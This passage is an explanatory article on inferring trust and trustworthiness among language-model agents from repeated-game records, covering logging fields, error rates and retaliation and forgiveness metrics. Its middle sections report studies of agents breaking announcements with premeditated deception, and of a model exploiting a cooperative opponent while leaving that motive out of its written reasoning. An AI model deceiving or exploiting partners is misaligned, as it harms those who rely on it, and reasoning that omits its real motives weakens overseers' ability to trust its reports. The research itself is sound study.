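# Measuring trust between AI agents from records of repeated cooperation and defection

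## What is a repeated game, and what do trust and trustworthiness mean in it?

A repeated game is a game that the same players play several times in a row, each seeing what the other did before. One simultaneous choice by both players is a round, and the whole series of rounds is a match. To study how AI agents treat one another, researchers have two agents play a repeated game, record every choice to cooperate or defect, and try to infer from the record how far each agent relies on its partner and whether its partner could safely rely on it. The players are language-model agents, which are language models that choose actions in an environment, in this case the moves of a game. Language models are the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

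People want to measure trust between AI agents because they expect agents to deal with agents that belong to someone else. Suppose a household's shopping agent orders a part from a repair firm's sales agent and has to pay before delivery. Neither owner controls the other's agent, and the shopping agent cannot see the sales agent's instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that an agent with a task to hand over can do it itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, pass it to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework and does not report on a working market. It points out that agents acting for different people and organisations may have objectives that the other side does not know. A record of other agents' past conduct, whether its own or from a public registry, might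 help an agent decide which of them to deal with, provided someone has worked out what the recorded moves mean.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual game for this purpose is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent is the cooperative move and confessing is the defection. With the most common payoffs, in points, the game looks like this:

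| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

Game theorists label the four numbers T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, 0). Two inequalities define the repeated version of the game:

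T > R > P > S  and  2R > T + S

The first condition creates the dilemma, and the second matters only when the players meet more than once. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) explains that the second condition prevents two players from profiting by taking turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, turn-taking earns each player 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

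In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. A player who cares only about points will therefore defect without needing to predict the partner's choice. Two such players get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

### Why repetition changes the game

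In a longer match, the partner can retaliate against a defection in the next round, and the defector may then lose more than the 2 points it gained. The expected loss depends on the continuation probability, written δ, which is the chance that another round follows the present one. If δ is constant, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9.

Take the harshest possible answer. Under a strategy called Grim Trigger, a player cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. Suppose both players follow it. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3 points now, 3 more with probability δ, 3 more with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now collects 5 and then faces mutual defection, worth 1 point in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least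 as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

or, for any payoffs, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At exactly 0.5 the two plans tie at 6 points. Waiting to defect later does not help, because with a constant δ every round presents the same comparison. The threat is also credible, since a player whose partner will defect forever has nothing better to do than defect too. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reaches the same condition on a rescaled game, with mutual defection worth 0 and temptation worth 1. There the reward r from cooperation must satisfy r + δ ≥ 1, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 rescale to r = 0.5.

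In theory, cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is last. If both know that a match has ten rounds, they defect in round 10 because no later round remains in which to punish them. In round 9, both know that round 10 will bring defection whatever they do now, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. It also applies when the length isn't fixed but there is a commonly known upper limit, such as when an experimenter tells the agents that no match will run past 100 rounds.

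The argument assumes that each player stays certain of the other's logic even after a long run of cooperation that contradicts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slight doubt about that logic can make frequent cooperation rational. People behave much the same in long matches of fixed length as in matches of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. But in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared randomly ending games with fixed-length controls and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism.

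Experimenters therefore usually end matches at random and tell the players the odds. Some tests of AI agents do the same. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) continues each repeated game with a fixed probability after every round and calculates the minimum probability needed to sustain cooperation. For the prisoner's dilemma, the calculation assumes permanent punishment, which simplifies the limited punishments in the paper's code.

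Passing the threshold makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Constant defection by both players remains stable at every value of δ, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. The threshold also leaves out the payoff S, which matters to a player who is unsure whether the partner will cooperate. Suppose a player thinks the partner follows Grim Trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.6, following Grim Trigger against a Grim Trigger partner earns 7.5 points, while constant defection earns 6.5. Against a constant defector, Grim Trigger earns 1.5 points and constant defection earns 2.5. The possible gain and loss are both 1 point, so cooperating first is worthwhile only if q is at least one half. At δ = 0.9, the possible gain grows to 16 points while the possible loss stays at 1, so a q of 1/17 is enough. A player who cooperates first shows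 trust by risking that loss based on a guess about the partner.

Human players seem to respond to this risk. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers and found that cooperation in the first round falls as the loss from meeting a defector rises. High cooperation emerges only where cooperating is a good choice even for a player who is quite unsure what the partner will do. Experience also mattered. For one set of payoffs, their statistical model predicts that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 lifts first-round cooperation from about 49 to 62 per cent in people's first match, and from about 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth.

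### Five strategies and Axelrod's tournaments

A strategy is a rule that gives the next move, or its probability, for every history of play. Five strategies appear often in this literature. The last column of the table shows how each would play six rounds against a partner who plays C, D, C, C, D, C, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Strategy | Rule | Moves in rounds 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
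| Always Cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C |
| Always Defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | C C D C C D |
| Grim Trigger | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for good | C C D D D D |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Cooperate first; then repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, and switch if it earned 1 or 0 | C C D D D C |

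Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is the least intuitive of the five strategies. It switches to defecting after the partner defects in round 2, and keeps defecting because it earns 5 points in each of the next two rounds. Mutual defection in round 5 earns it only 1 point, so it returns to cooperating in round 6. Its moves are the same as Grim Trigger's until round 6. If the partner never retaliated, it would keep exploiting them until the match ended.

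Tit-for-Tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Each program people submitted played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-Tat had the highest average score among 14 entries in the first tournament and again among 63 in the second, where the players did not know how long a match would last. Axelrod attributed this to several traits, three of which researchers still use to measure play: niceness (never being the first to defect), retaliation (answering a defection with a defection) and forgiveness (returning to cooperation afterwards). In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original program code and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, but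 other entries overtook it when each move had a 1 per cent chance of flipping by accident. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th, and it was not Tit-for-Tat. Axelrod's entrants were mostly cooperative, which favoured Tit-for-Tat.

### Trusting, being trustworthy, cooperating and being competent

Trust is an agent's willingness to rely on a partner at some risk to itself, and trustworthiness is an agent's tendency not to exploit a partner who relies on it. Neither term appears in the five rules, where cooperation is only the move marked C. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates both risks getting 0 and passes up the chance to get 5 by defecting against a partner who cooperates. An observer who sees only the C cannot tell how much the player was relying on its partner and how much it was choosing not to exploit it.

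The trust game separates trust from trustworthiness by having the players move in turn. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the best-known version. An investor and a trustee, anonymous to each other, start with 10 dollars each. The investor may send any part of this to the trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee may then send some back or keep everything. EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the example of an investor who sends all 10 dollars, leaving the investor with nothing and the trustee with 40. Any return of 10 dollars or more leaves the investor no worse off than at the start, and a return of 20 gives each of them 20. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing.

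The amount sent measures the investor's trust, and the share returned measures the trustee's trustworthiness. To measure both in one agent, an experimenter has to have it play both roles, because an agent can show one without the other. For example, it might send the full 10 dollars as investor and keep all 40 as trustee. A trustee who never receives anything has no chance to show whether it is trustworthy, so a careful scorer would leave its trustworthiness score blank instead of marking it zero.

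Neither amount is a pure measure of trust or trustworthiness. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that investors lost money on average in the 1995 experiment and in many later ones. If people sent money only to get more back, they kept making bad bets. They may send some of it out of generosity, so researchers also run the dictator game, in which the recipient has no move to make and the sender can't hope for a return.

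The 1995 experiment also had each pair play only once, so that reputation and the threat of punishment could not explain what people sent back. In a repeated match, they could. A trustee who returns 20 dollars in round 1 may be honest, or may want to receive another 10 dollars in round 2. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same ambiguity. Above the threshold of 0.5, a purely selfish player facing Grim Trigger does best by cooperating, so one would expect a long run of cooperation from such a player as well as from a scrupulous one.

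An agent can also cooperate without trusting its partner. If it follows Always Cooperate, it makes the same move whatever it expects of its partner, so we can't infer its expectations from its moves. Defection is just as ambiguous, since a player may defect because it fears getting 0 or because it is confident that its partner will cooperate and wants the 5. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, criticize much of the earlier work for treating cooperative choices as trust, which confuses an outcome with one of its causes. They instead measure trust by how far an agent stops checking what its partner does.

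Competence is a separate matter. For Tomašev and colleagues, trust in an agent that takes on a task should match what the agent can actually do. Competence matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, because any agent can choose C or D, although it may still misread the payoffs or lose track of the history. It matters much more outside the game. The repair firm's agent may fail to deliver the part because it kept the money or because it misread the order. Someone who records both failures as defections will give both kinds of agent the same score, though a clearer order form would fix only the misreading.

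## What must be recorded in each round?

Suppose two agents, A and B, play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. These are their moves:

| | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C C C D C | C C C C C | C D D C C | C D C D C |
| **B** | C C D C C | C C D C C | D D C C C | C C D C C |

Both agents cooperated in 15 of the 20 rounds (75 per cent) and scored 54 points each, so these totals do not distinguish them. The order of their moves shows that B usually defected first. A defection is provoked if the partner defected in the round before, and otherwise it is unprovoked. A defected in rounds 4, 12, 13, 17 and 19, and all of these defections except the one in round 17 were provoked. B defected in rounds 3, 8, 11, 12 and 18, and only the defection in round 18 was provoked.

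A record must therefore include both players' moves, in order. For language-model agents it must include much more, because a small change to a model's prompt (the text it receives) can greatly change how it plays, and because software has to turn the model's written reply into a C or a D. The table lists the main fields and a mistake that each one prevents.

| What to record | Mistake it prevents |
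|---|---|
| Both players' moves, in order | Treating retaliation and exploitation alike |
| The history and payoffs each agent saw | Crediting an agent with forgiving a defection it could no longer see |
| The full prompt, in its original language | Blaming an agent for a contradictory instruction |
| The exact model version, sampling settings and date | Confusing two models that a provider sold under one name |
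| What the prompt said about the length of the match | Mistaking a last-round defection for a general habit |
| Any memory from earlier matches | Calling a defection unprovoked when it answers an old one |
| The raw reply, any retries and any substituted move | Counting the software's default move as the agent's choice |

### What the agents saw

An agent's prompt often includes only part of the match's history. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, showed their model only the ten most recent rounds. If A had the same limit, its prompt in round 14 would cover rounds 4 to 13 and omit B's defection in round 3. An analyst with the complete record might think A had forgiven that defection, when A no longer had any information about it.

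The number of past rounds an agent can see can also change how it plays. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play matches of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see, from 0 to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more throughout. In the prisoner's dilemma, the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it saw two rounds and 20.6 per cent when it saw 80.

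Liu and colleagues also replaced the true history with an invented, cooperative one of the same length, and much of the lost cooperation came back. No one could have explained this from a record of the real moves alone, because the agents were responding to events that never happened.

Recorded payoffs provide a useful check on the data, even though they can be calculated from the moves. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,000 ten-round matches at ten payoff scales. Their software produced results only if the payoffs in every match agreed with that match's assigned scale, which would catch a mislabelled file. Their prompt called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and a later reader who had only the letters could easily confuse the two.

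The record should include the full text of the prompt, not just a description. Han and colleagues used existing prompts in five languages, and the Arabic and Chinese versions contradicted themselves by listing the payoffs as penalties but telling the agent to maximise its reward. If an agent read the penalties as rewards, Option B, which counts as cooperation, would give it the larger number whatever its partner did. An agent that cared only about its own reward would then appear to cooperate perfectly, and a record that described the prompt only as "Chinese" would not show why.

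Even the layout of a prompt can affect cooperation. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave pairs of GPT-5.2 agents the same description of a competitive player in different formats. The pairs cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the description was in prose and 23.0 per cent when it was a bulleted list.

The prompt may also contain information about when the match will end. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the total number of rounds and the number remaining. If A and B had this information, A's defection in round 19 could be retaliation for round 18 or an attempt to gain 5 points before the match ended. If they knew only the chance of another round, the second explanation would be much weaker.

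The record should include both the stated chance of another round and the rule that actually ended the match, because the two can differ. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their model that each round had a 70 per cent chance of leading to another, but every match ran for 30 rounds. If the stated chance had been real, the average match would have lasted 3.3 rounds and only about one in 31,000 would have reached round 30. The prompt also gave the round number, so a model could in principle detect the mismatch.

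Earlier matches may also influence an agent's choices. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. They arranged the pairings so that nobody met the same partner twice or could affect a future partner's play through someone else. An experimenter can clear an AI agent's memory between matches, but outside the laboratory an agent may keep notes. If A and B had met before, B's defection in round 3 might be a response to something A did in the earlier match, so the record should include any notes an agent brings to a match.

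### The model and its replies

A provider can attach the same product name to a newer version of a model, so the name alone isn't enough to identify the model. Han and colleagues used six model identifiers, only four of which contained a date. They excluded one of the two undated models, a preview version, from their main results. Their files also lack the time of each request, so an outsider can only date the work to between early August and early September 2026.

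The sampling settings matter because a language model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and another called top-p excludes the least likely words. Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, Liu and colleagues 0.7, and Han and colleagues 1.0. A model that tends to cooperate will usually defect by chance more often at a high temperature, so the same model could produce quite different records in the three experiments.

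Software then has to find a move in the model's reply, and sometimes it fails. Ye and colleagues ask the model once more and record a defection if that fails too. Han and colleagues allow two more attempts before doing the same, and they point out that this default can lower the measured cooperation rate but cannot raise it. They set a limit of 2 per cent on such substitutions, which would still allow 800 in each model's 40,000 decisions. They can report how the actual substitution rate varied with language and payoff scale for only one of their six models.

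Defaulting to defection when a reply can't be parsed is a poor choice for measuring trust, because it makes an agent with bad formatting look hostile. The partner may also retaliate, and the agent may then retaliate in turn. Marking the round as missing would protect the first agent's score, but the partner still needs a move to respond to. The record should therefore include the raw reply and mark the substituted move, so that an analyst can exclude that move and treat the next few rounds with caution.

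### Execution errors

A substituted move is one kind of execution error, which is a recorded move that differs from the one the agent's strategy called for. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) models such errors by flipping each intended move to its opposite with a fixed probability ε. Each player's move flips independently, so both come out as intended with probability (1 − ε)². If ε is 0.05, this is about 0.90, so about one round in ten contains at least one error. A 20-round match has 40 moves, so it would contain two errors on average, and 13 per cent of such matches would have none.

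Could errors of this kind explain the unprovoked defections of A and B? Suppose that each agent meant to cooperate whenever its partner had not just defected. Each then had 15 opportunities for an unprovoked slip: round 1, and the 14 later rounds that followed a cooperation by its partner. With a 5 per cent error rate, the probability of one or more slips is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

A made one unprovoked defection, which is about what one would expect from an agent that always meant well. For B, the relevant figure is the probability of four or more slips. One gets it by adding up the probabilities of exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 slips and subtracting the total from 1:

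1 − (0.463 + 0.366 + 0.135 + 0.031) ≈ 0.005

Errors are therefore a poor explanation for B's record if the 5 per cent rate is about right. The probability of four or more errors rises to 0.06 at an error rate of 10 per cent, and to 0.35 at 20 per cent. These higher rates are reasonable to consider, since Han and colleagues used simulated play with error rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent to train and test a program that matches agents to strategies.

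The test also assumes that errors are independent, but a single cause, such as a misreading of the history, might explain B's defections in both rounds 11 and 12. If those two count as one event, the relevant probability is that of three or more slips, which is about 0.04. If instead B's replies in those rounds were unreadable and the software entered the defections, B made only two unprovoked defections in 13 rounds, and the probability of two or more is 0.14. A's defections in rounds 12 and 13 would then also be retaliation for moves that B never chose. A complete record would show what happened.

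Someone who screens many agents should expect false alarms. Among 1,000 agents that intend to cooperate unless provoked but slip 5 per cent of the time, five or six would look as bad as B after 15 opportunities.

The word "unprovoked" also needs care, because it refers only to the partner's move in the previous round. Most of a Grim Trigger player's defections can therefore count as unprovoked, even though they all respond to the partner's first defection. B's defection in round 3 can't be explained this way, because A had not yet defected. More rounds of play also can't distinguish an agent that always means to cooperate but slips one time in 20 from an agent whose strategy is to defect at random one time in 20, because both leave the same kind of record.

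People judge their partners differently when they know that errors are possible. In the main experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues, the software flipped one move in eight. Players knew this rate and learned when their own move had flipped, but they saw only their partner's final move. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, they cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. A player may therefore not retaliate because of what it knows about errors, so the record should include any information about errors in the prompt.

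In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) then showed players their partner's intended move beside the actual one. Cooperation rose to the level seen in games without errors, and more than two thirds of the players used strategies that ignored the actual move. Intentions are therefore worth recording when available. The experimenters knew them because their own software switched some intended moves to the opposite move. With language-model agents, the closest equivalent is asking an agent what it plans to do before it acts.

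### Plans, announcements and actions

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds together. In each round, every agent first privately wrote down the action it intended to take, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn, and each could see the announcements made before its own. Finally, each agent saw all the announcements and chose its real action, which could differ from the one it had announced. After the round, the agents saw the results and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings were included in the next round's planning prompt.

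With all three stages on record, an analyst can make two comparisons:

| Announcement matches private plan? | Action matches announcement? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent was honest throughout |
| No | Yes | It planned to mislead but did what it had announced |
| Yes | No | It announced its real plan and then changed course |
| No | No | It misled the others as planned |

The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the private plan:

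premeditation rate = (cases where action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (cases where action ≠ announcement)

For example, GPT-5.2 agents in one game broke 29.2 per cent of their announcements. They changed course in 27.9 per cent of cases and misled the others as planned in 1.3 per cent. The premeditation rate, which is the share of broken announcements that were planned deceptions, was therefore 1.3/29.2, or about 4.5 per cent.

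The formula has a small flaw. In a game where an agent can contribute 0 to 5 tokens, it might plan to give 1, announce 5 and then give 3. Shi and colleagues write that such a case should not count as premeditated, because the action matched neither the plan nor the announcement, but their formula counts it. The problem can't arise with only two possible actions. Anyone who has saved the plan, announcement and action, and not just the label, can recalculate the rate either way.

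The study covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the first two, so the results describe these versions only. There were six games and 126 experimental conditions, of which 18 used five copies of one model and 108 used mixed groups. With 20 repeats of each, this came to about 126,000 sets of plan, announcement and action. In the groups with a single model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

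| Model | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the smallest effort anyone makes, so a misleading announcement gains little. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to give up a small gain or the whole group suffers. In the Tragedy of the Commons, a lake's fish stock collapses if the agents together catch too many, and in El Farol Bar, going out is fun only if fewer than half the agents go. The sixth game, Public Goods, rewards agents who let others contribute to a shared pool. A single promise-breaking score for any of these models would be close to meaningless without a record of which game it played.

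Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over the ten rounds:

- **Steadily high.** GPT-5.2 broke 90 to 100 per cent of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma.
- **A quick fall.** Claude began the same game by breaking all of them, dropped to 6 per cent in the second round and then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent.
- **A slow fall.** Llama went from 72 to 10 per cent in Weakest Link, and Claude from 95 to 41 per cent in the Tragedy of the Commons.
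- **A rise.** GPT-5.2 went from 10 per cent to between 31 and 38 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

A record that covered only the first round would have made Claude look as deceptive as GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma.

The same game shows why announcements can't replace actions. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one, the cooperative choice, gives 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 points and pays only a fifth of the extra cost, or 1.2 points. Everyone is therefore tempted to switch, but if all five do, each ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if everyone chose the cheap dish.

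Llama broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements in this game, slightly more than GPT-5.2. But the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, which earned them an average of 2.99 points. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2. Claude became mostly honest after the first round, but its average payoff stayed at 2 points, which means that its agents kept ordering the expensive dish and now announced it. An analyst who equated honesty with cooperation would wrongly conclude that Claude was more cooperative than Llama.

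Even the agents' own trust ratings followed honesty more than generosity. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma, all of them kept ordering the expensive dish. But they soon began to announce their orders truthfully, and their average trust rating of one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0.

The record should also include the makeup of the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent that announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama relied on announcements that the other models treated as empty talk. But two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 points more than their partners.

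The private plans are weaker evidence than the actions. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, the premeditation rate was above 90 per cent, but the experiment's design may have pushed it up. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which implies that the two might differ. The final prompt then included the agent's plan just before it acted, which may have encouraged it to follow through. Shi and colleagues call the measure self-reported, because a plan is also text generated by the model and may not reflect the process that produced the action.

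### What written reasoning adds

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can help show whether an agent defected to exploit its partner or to protect itself, which the moves alone don't show. Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, as it played 50 matches against each of five fixed opponents: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and a random player. They cut the reasoning off after every sentence, asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

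A list of moves records a defection as D whether the model was exploiting its opponent or had misidentified it. In round 14 of one match against Always Cooperate, the model concluded from the history that its opponent had cooperated whatever it did, and within about five sentences it had switched to defection. This looks like deliberate exploitation. Against Tit-for-Tat, many of its defections came from a mistake. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook Tit-for-Tat for Always Defect, so it defected when cooperation would have been the better move. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier and then abandoned that answer. The average probability it gave to the best move against Tit-for-Tat fell from 0.71 before the reasoning to 0.35 afterwards. Fixing these mistaken defections would mean working on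 how the model reads a history.

There is some evidence that the model's written reasoning influences its decision and doesn't just justify it afterwards. The model's view of its opponent tended to change before its choice of move did, and deleting certain sentences changed what it was likely to write next. Liu and colleagues trained another model, Mistral-7B, on reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. They chose the training texts for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of the texts ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. The effect carried over to games with differently named moves, which makes simple copying less likely.

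But the written reasoning can leave things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words a model's internal activity makes more likely at each point. In 73.9 per cent of rounds, words such as "exploit" appeared among the top 20 candidates although the model never wrote any of them. For words about punishment and retaliation, the figure was 70.6 per cent. A word can easily reach the top 20 at some point in a long text, and its presence there does not show that the unwritten idea affected the move. The results also come from one model and from opponents that never adapted. Still, they are a good reason not to rule out a motive just because an agent's reasoning never mentions it.

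An agent's text may also repeat what the prompt suggested. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tells the agent to think about strategies "like Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate, Always Defect". An agent that then writes that it is playing Tit-for-Tat may only be repeating the phrase from the prompt, and an analyst would have to check its moves to see whether it is following that strategy.

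Asking for reasoning can change the result. When Liu and colleagues stopped asking their models to reason, long histories often reduced cooperation less. Each record should therefore include whether the agent had to explain its reasoning and whether it did so before or after choosing its move.

The safest way to use written reasoning is to derive a testable prediction from it. Suppose B wrote in round 8 that it expected A to keep cooperating and wanted the 5 points. If that was B's real motive, B should defect more often against partners that never retaliate. An experimenter can test this by pairing B with Always Cooperate.

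## How are retaliation and forgiveness calculated from the record?

To measure how an agent reacts to its partner, an analyst sorts the agent's moves by the outcome of the previous round. The four possible outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move written first. The share of cooperative moves after each outcome is a conditional cooperation probability. For example, P(C|CD) is the probability that the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected.

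In the 20-round match between A and B, each agent made 19 moves that followed an earlier round. In round 3, A cooperated and B defected. A's defection in round 4 therefore counts under CD for A, and B's cooperation in round 4 counts under DC for B. The full counts are:

| Previous round (own move first) | A cooperated next | B cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| CC: both cooperated | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
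| CD: only the partner defected | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| DC: only the agent itself defected | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| DD: both defected | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Grouping the rows by the partner's previous move shows how much each agent responded to the other. A cooperated in 13 of the 14 rounds that followed a cooperation by B (93 per cent), but in only 1 of the 5 that followed a defection (20 per cent). B cooperated in 10 of the 14 rounds that followed a cooperation by A (71 per cent) and in 4 of the 5 that followed a defection (80 per cent). A's moves depended heavily on what B had just done, while B hardly responded to A.

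A defected five times in rounds 2 to 20, and four of those defections came right after one of B's. If A's defections had fallen at random among those 19 rounds, the probability of four or more coming right after one of B's would have been about 0.006. Even a short record can therefore show that an agent responds to its partner, if the response is this strong.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the response to a single number, the "conditional cooperation drop", defined as P(C|CC) − P(C|CD). It is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 for A and 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05 for B. A drop near zero means being exploited makes little or no difference to the agent's next move. It doesn't show whether the agent always cooperates, always defects or moves at random, so the two probabilities should appear beside it.

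### Niceness, retaliation and forgiveness

The four probabilities are complete but hard to interpret, so researchers derive simpler measures from the same moves. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) gives formulas for several of the traits Axelrod described. The table below uses similar definitions.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niceness | 1 if the agent was not the first to defect, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
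| Unprovoked defection rate | Unprovoked defections, out of all rounds with no partner defection to answer | 1/15 | 4/15 |
| Retaliation rate | Defections in the next round, out of all partner defections | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Immediate forgiveness | Cooperations in the next round, out of all partner defections | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Forgiveness after the partner resumes | Returns to cooperation, out of all rounds where the agent had been punishing and the partner had just cooperated | 3/3 | 1/1 |

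Each match gives only one yes-or-no observation of niceness, so estimating it takes many matches. A's score also depends partly on B, because once B defected in round 3, A could no longer be the first to defect.

A small change in the definition of retaliation can reverse a comparison between two agents. Fontana and colleagues count retaliation only against unprovoked defections. By this rule, A retaliated against three of B's four unprovoked defections, and B retaliated against A's only one, in round 17. B now looks more retaliatory, scoring 100 per cent to A's 75. Perhaps B accepts punishment for its own defections but objects to unprovoked ones. One case is far too little to establish that, but an analyst who used only the broader retaliation rate would have no reason to test it.

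Forgiveness can mean either cooperating with a partner who has just defected, in the hope of ending the conflict, or waiting until the partner cooperates again and then no longer punishing it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) counts only cooperation immediately after a partner's defection as forgiveness, and defection at the same point as retaliation. The two rates therefore add up to 1, so each can be calculated from the other.

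Under that definition, Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger both have a forgiveness rate of zero, because they differ only after the partner has resumed cooperating. Fontana and colleagues allow for this by counting a penalty against a player that keeps defecting after its partner has resumed cooperating. A behaves much like Tit-for-Tat here. It immediately forgave only one of B's five defections, but it stopped punishing B each of the three times B resumed cooperating.

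P(C|DC) comes close to measuring this second kind of forgiveness, but it also counts returns to cooperation after an unprovoked defection. A's four cases under DC follow rounds 4, 13, 17 and 19. In three of them, A had been punishing B and then stopped. In round 17, A had defected without provocation, so its return to cooperation in round 18 was closer to remorse than to forgiveness. To separate the two, an analyst has to look back one more round to see whether the agent's defection was provoked.

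### Recovery and proportionality

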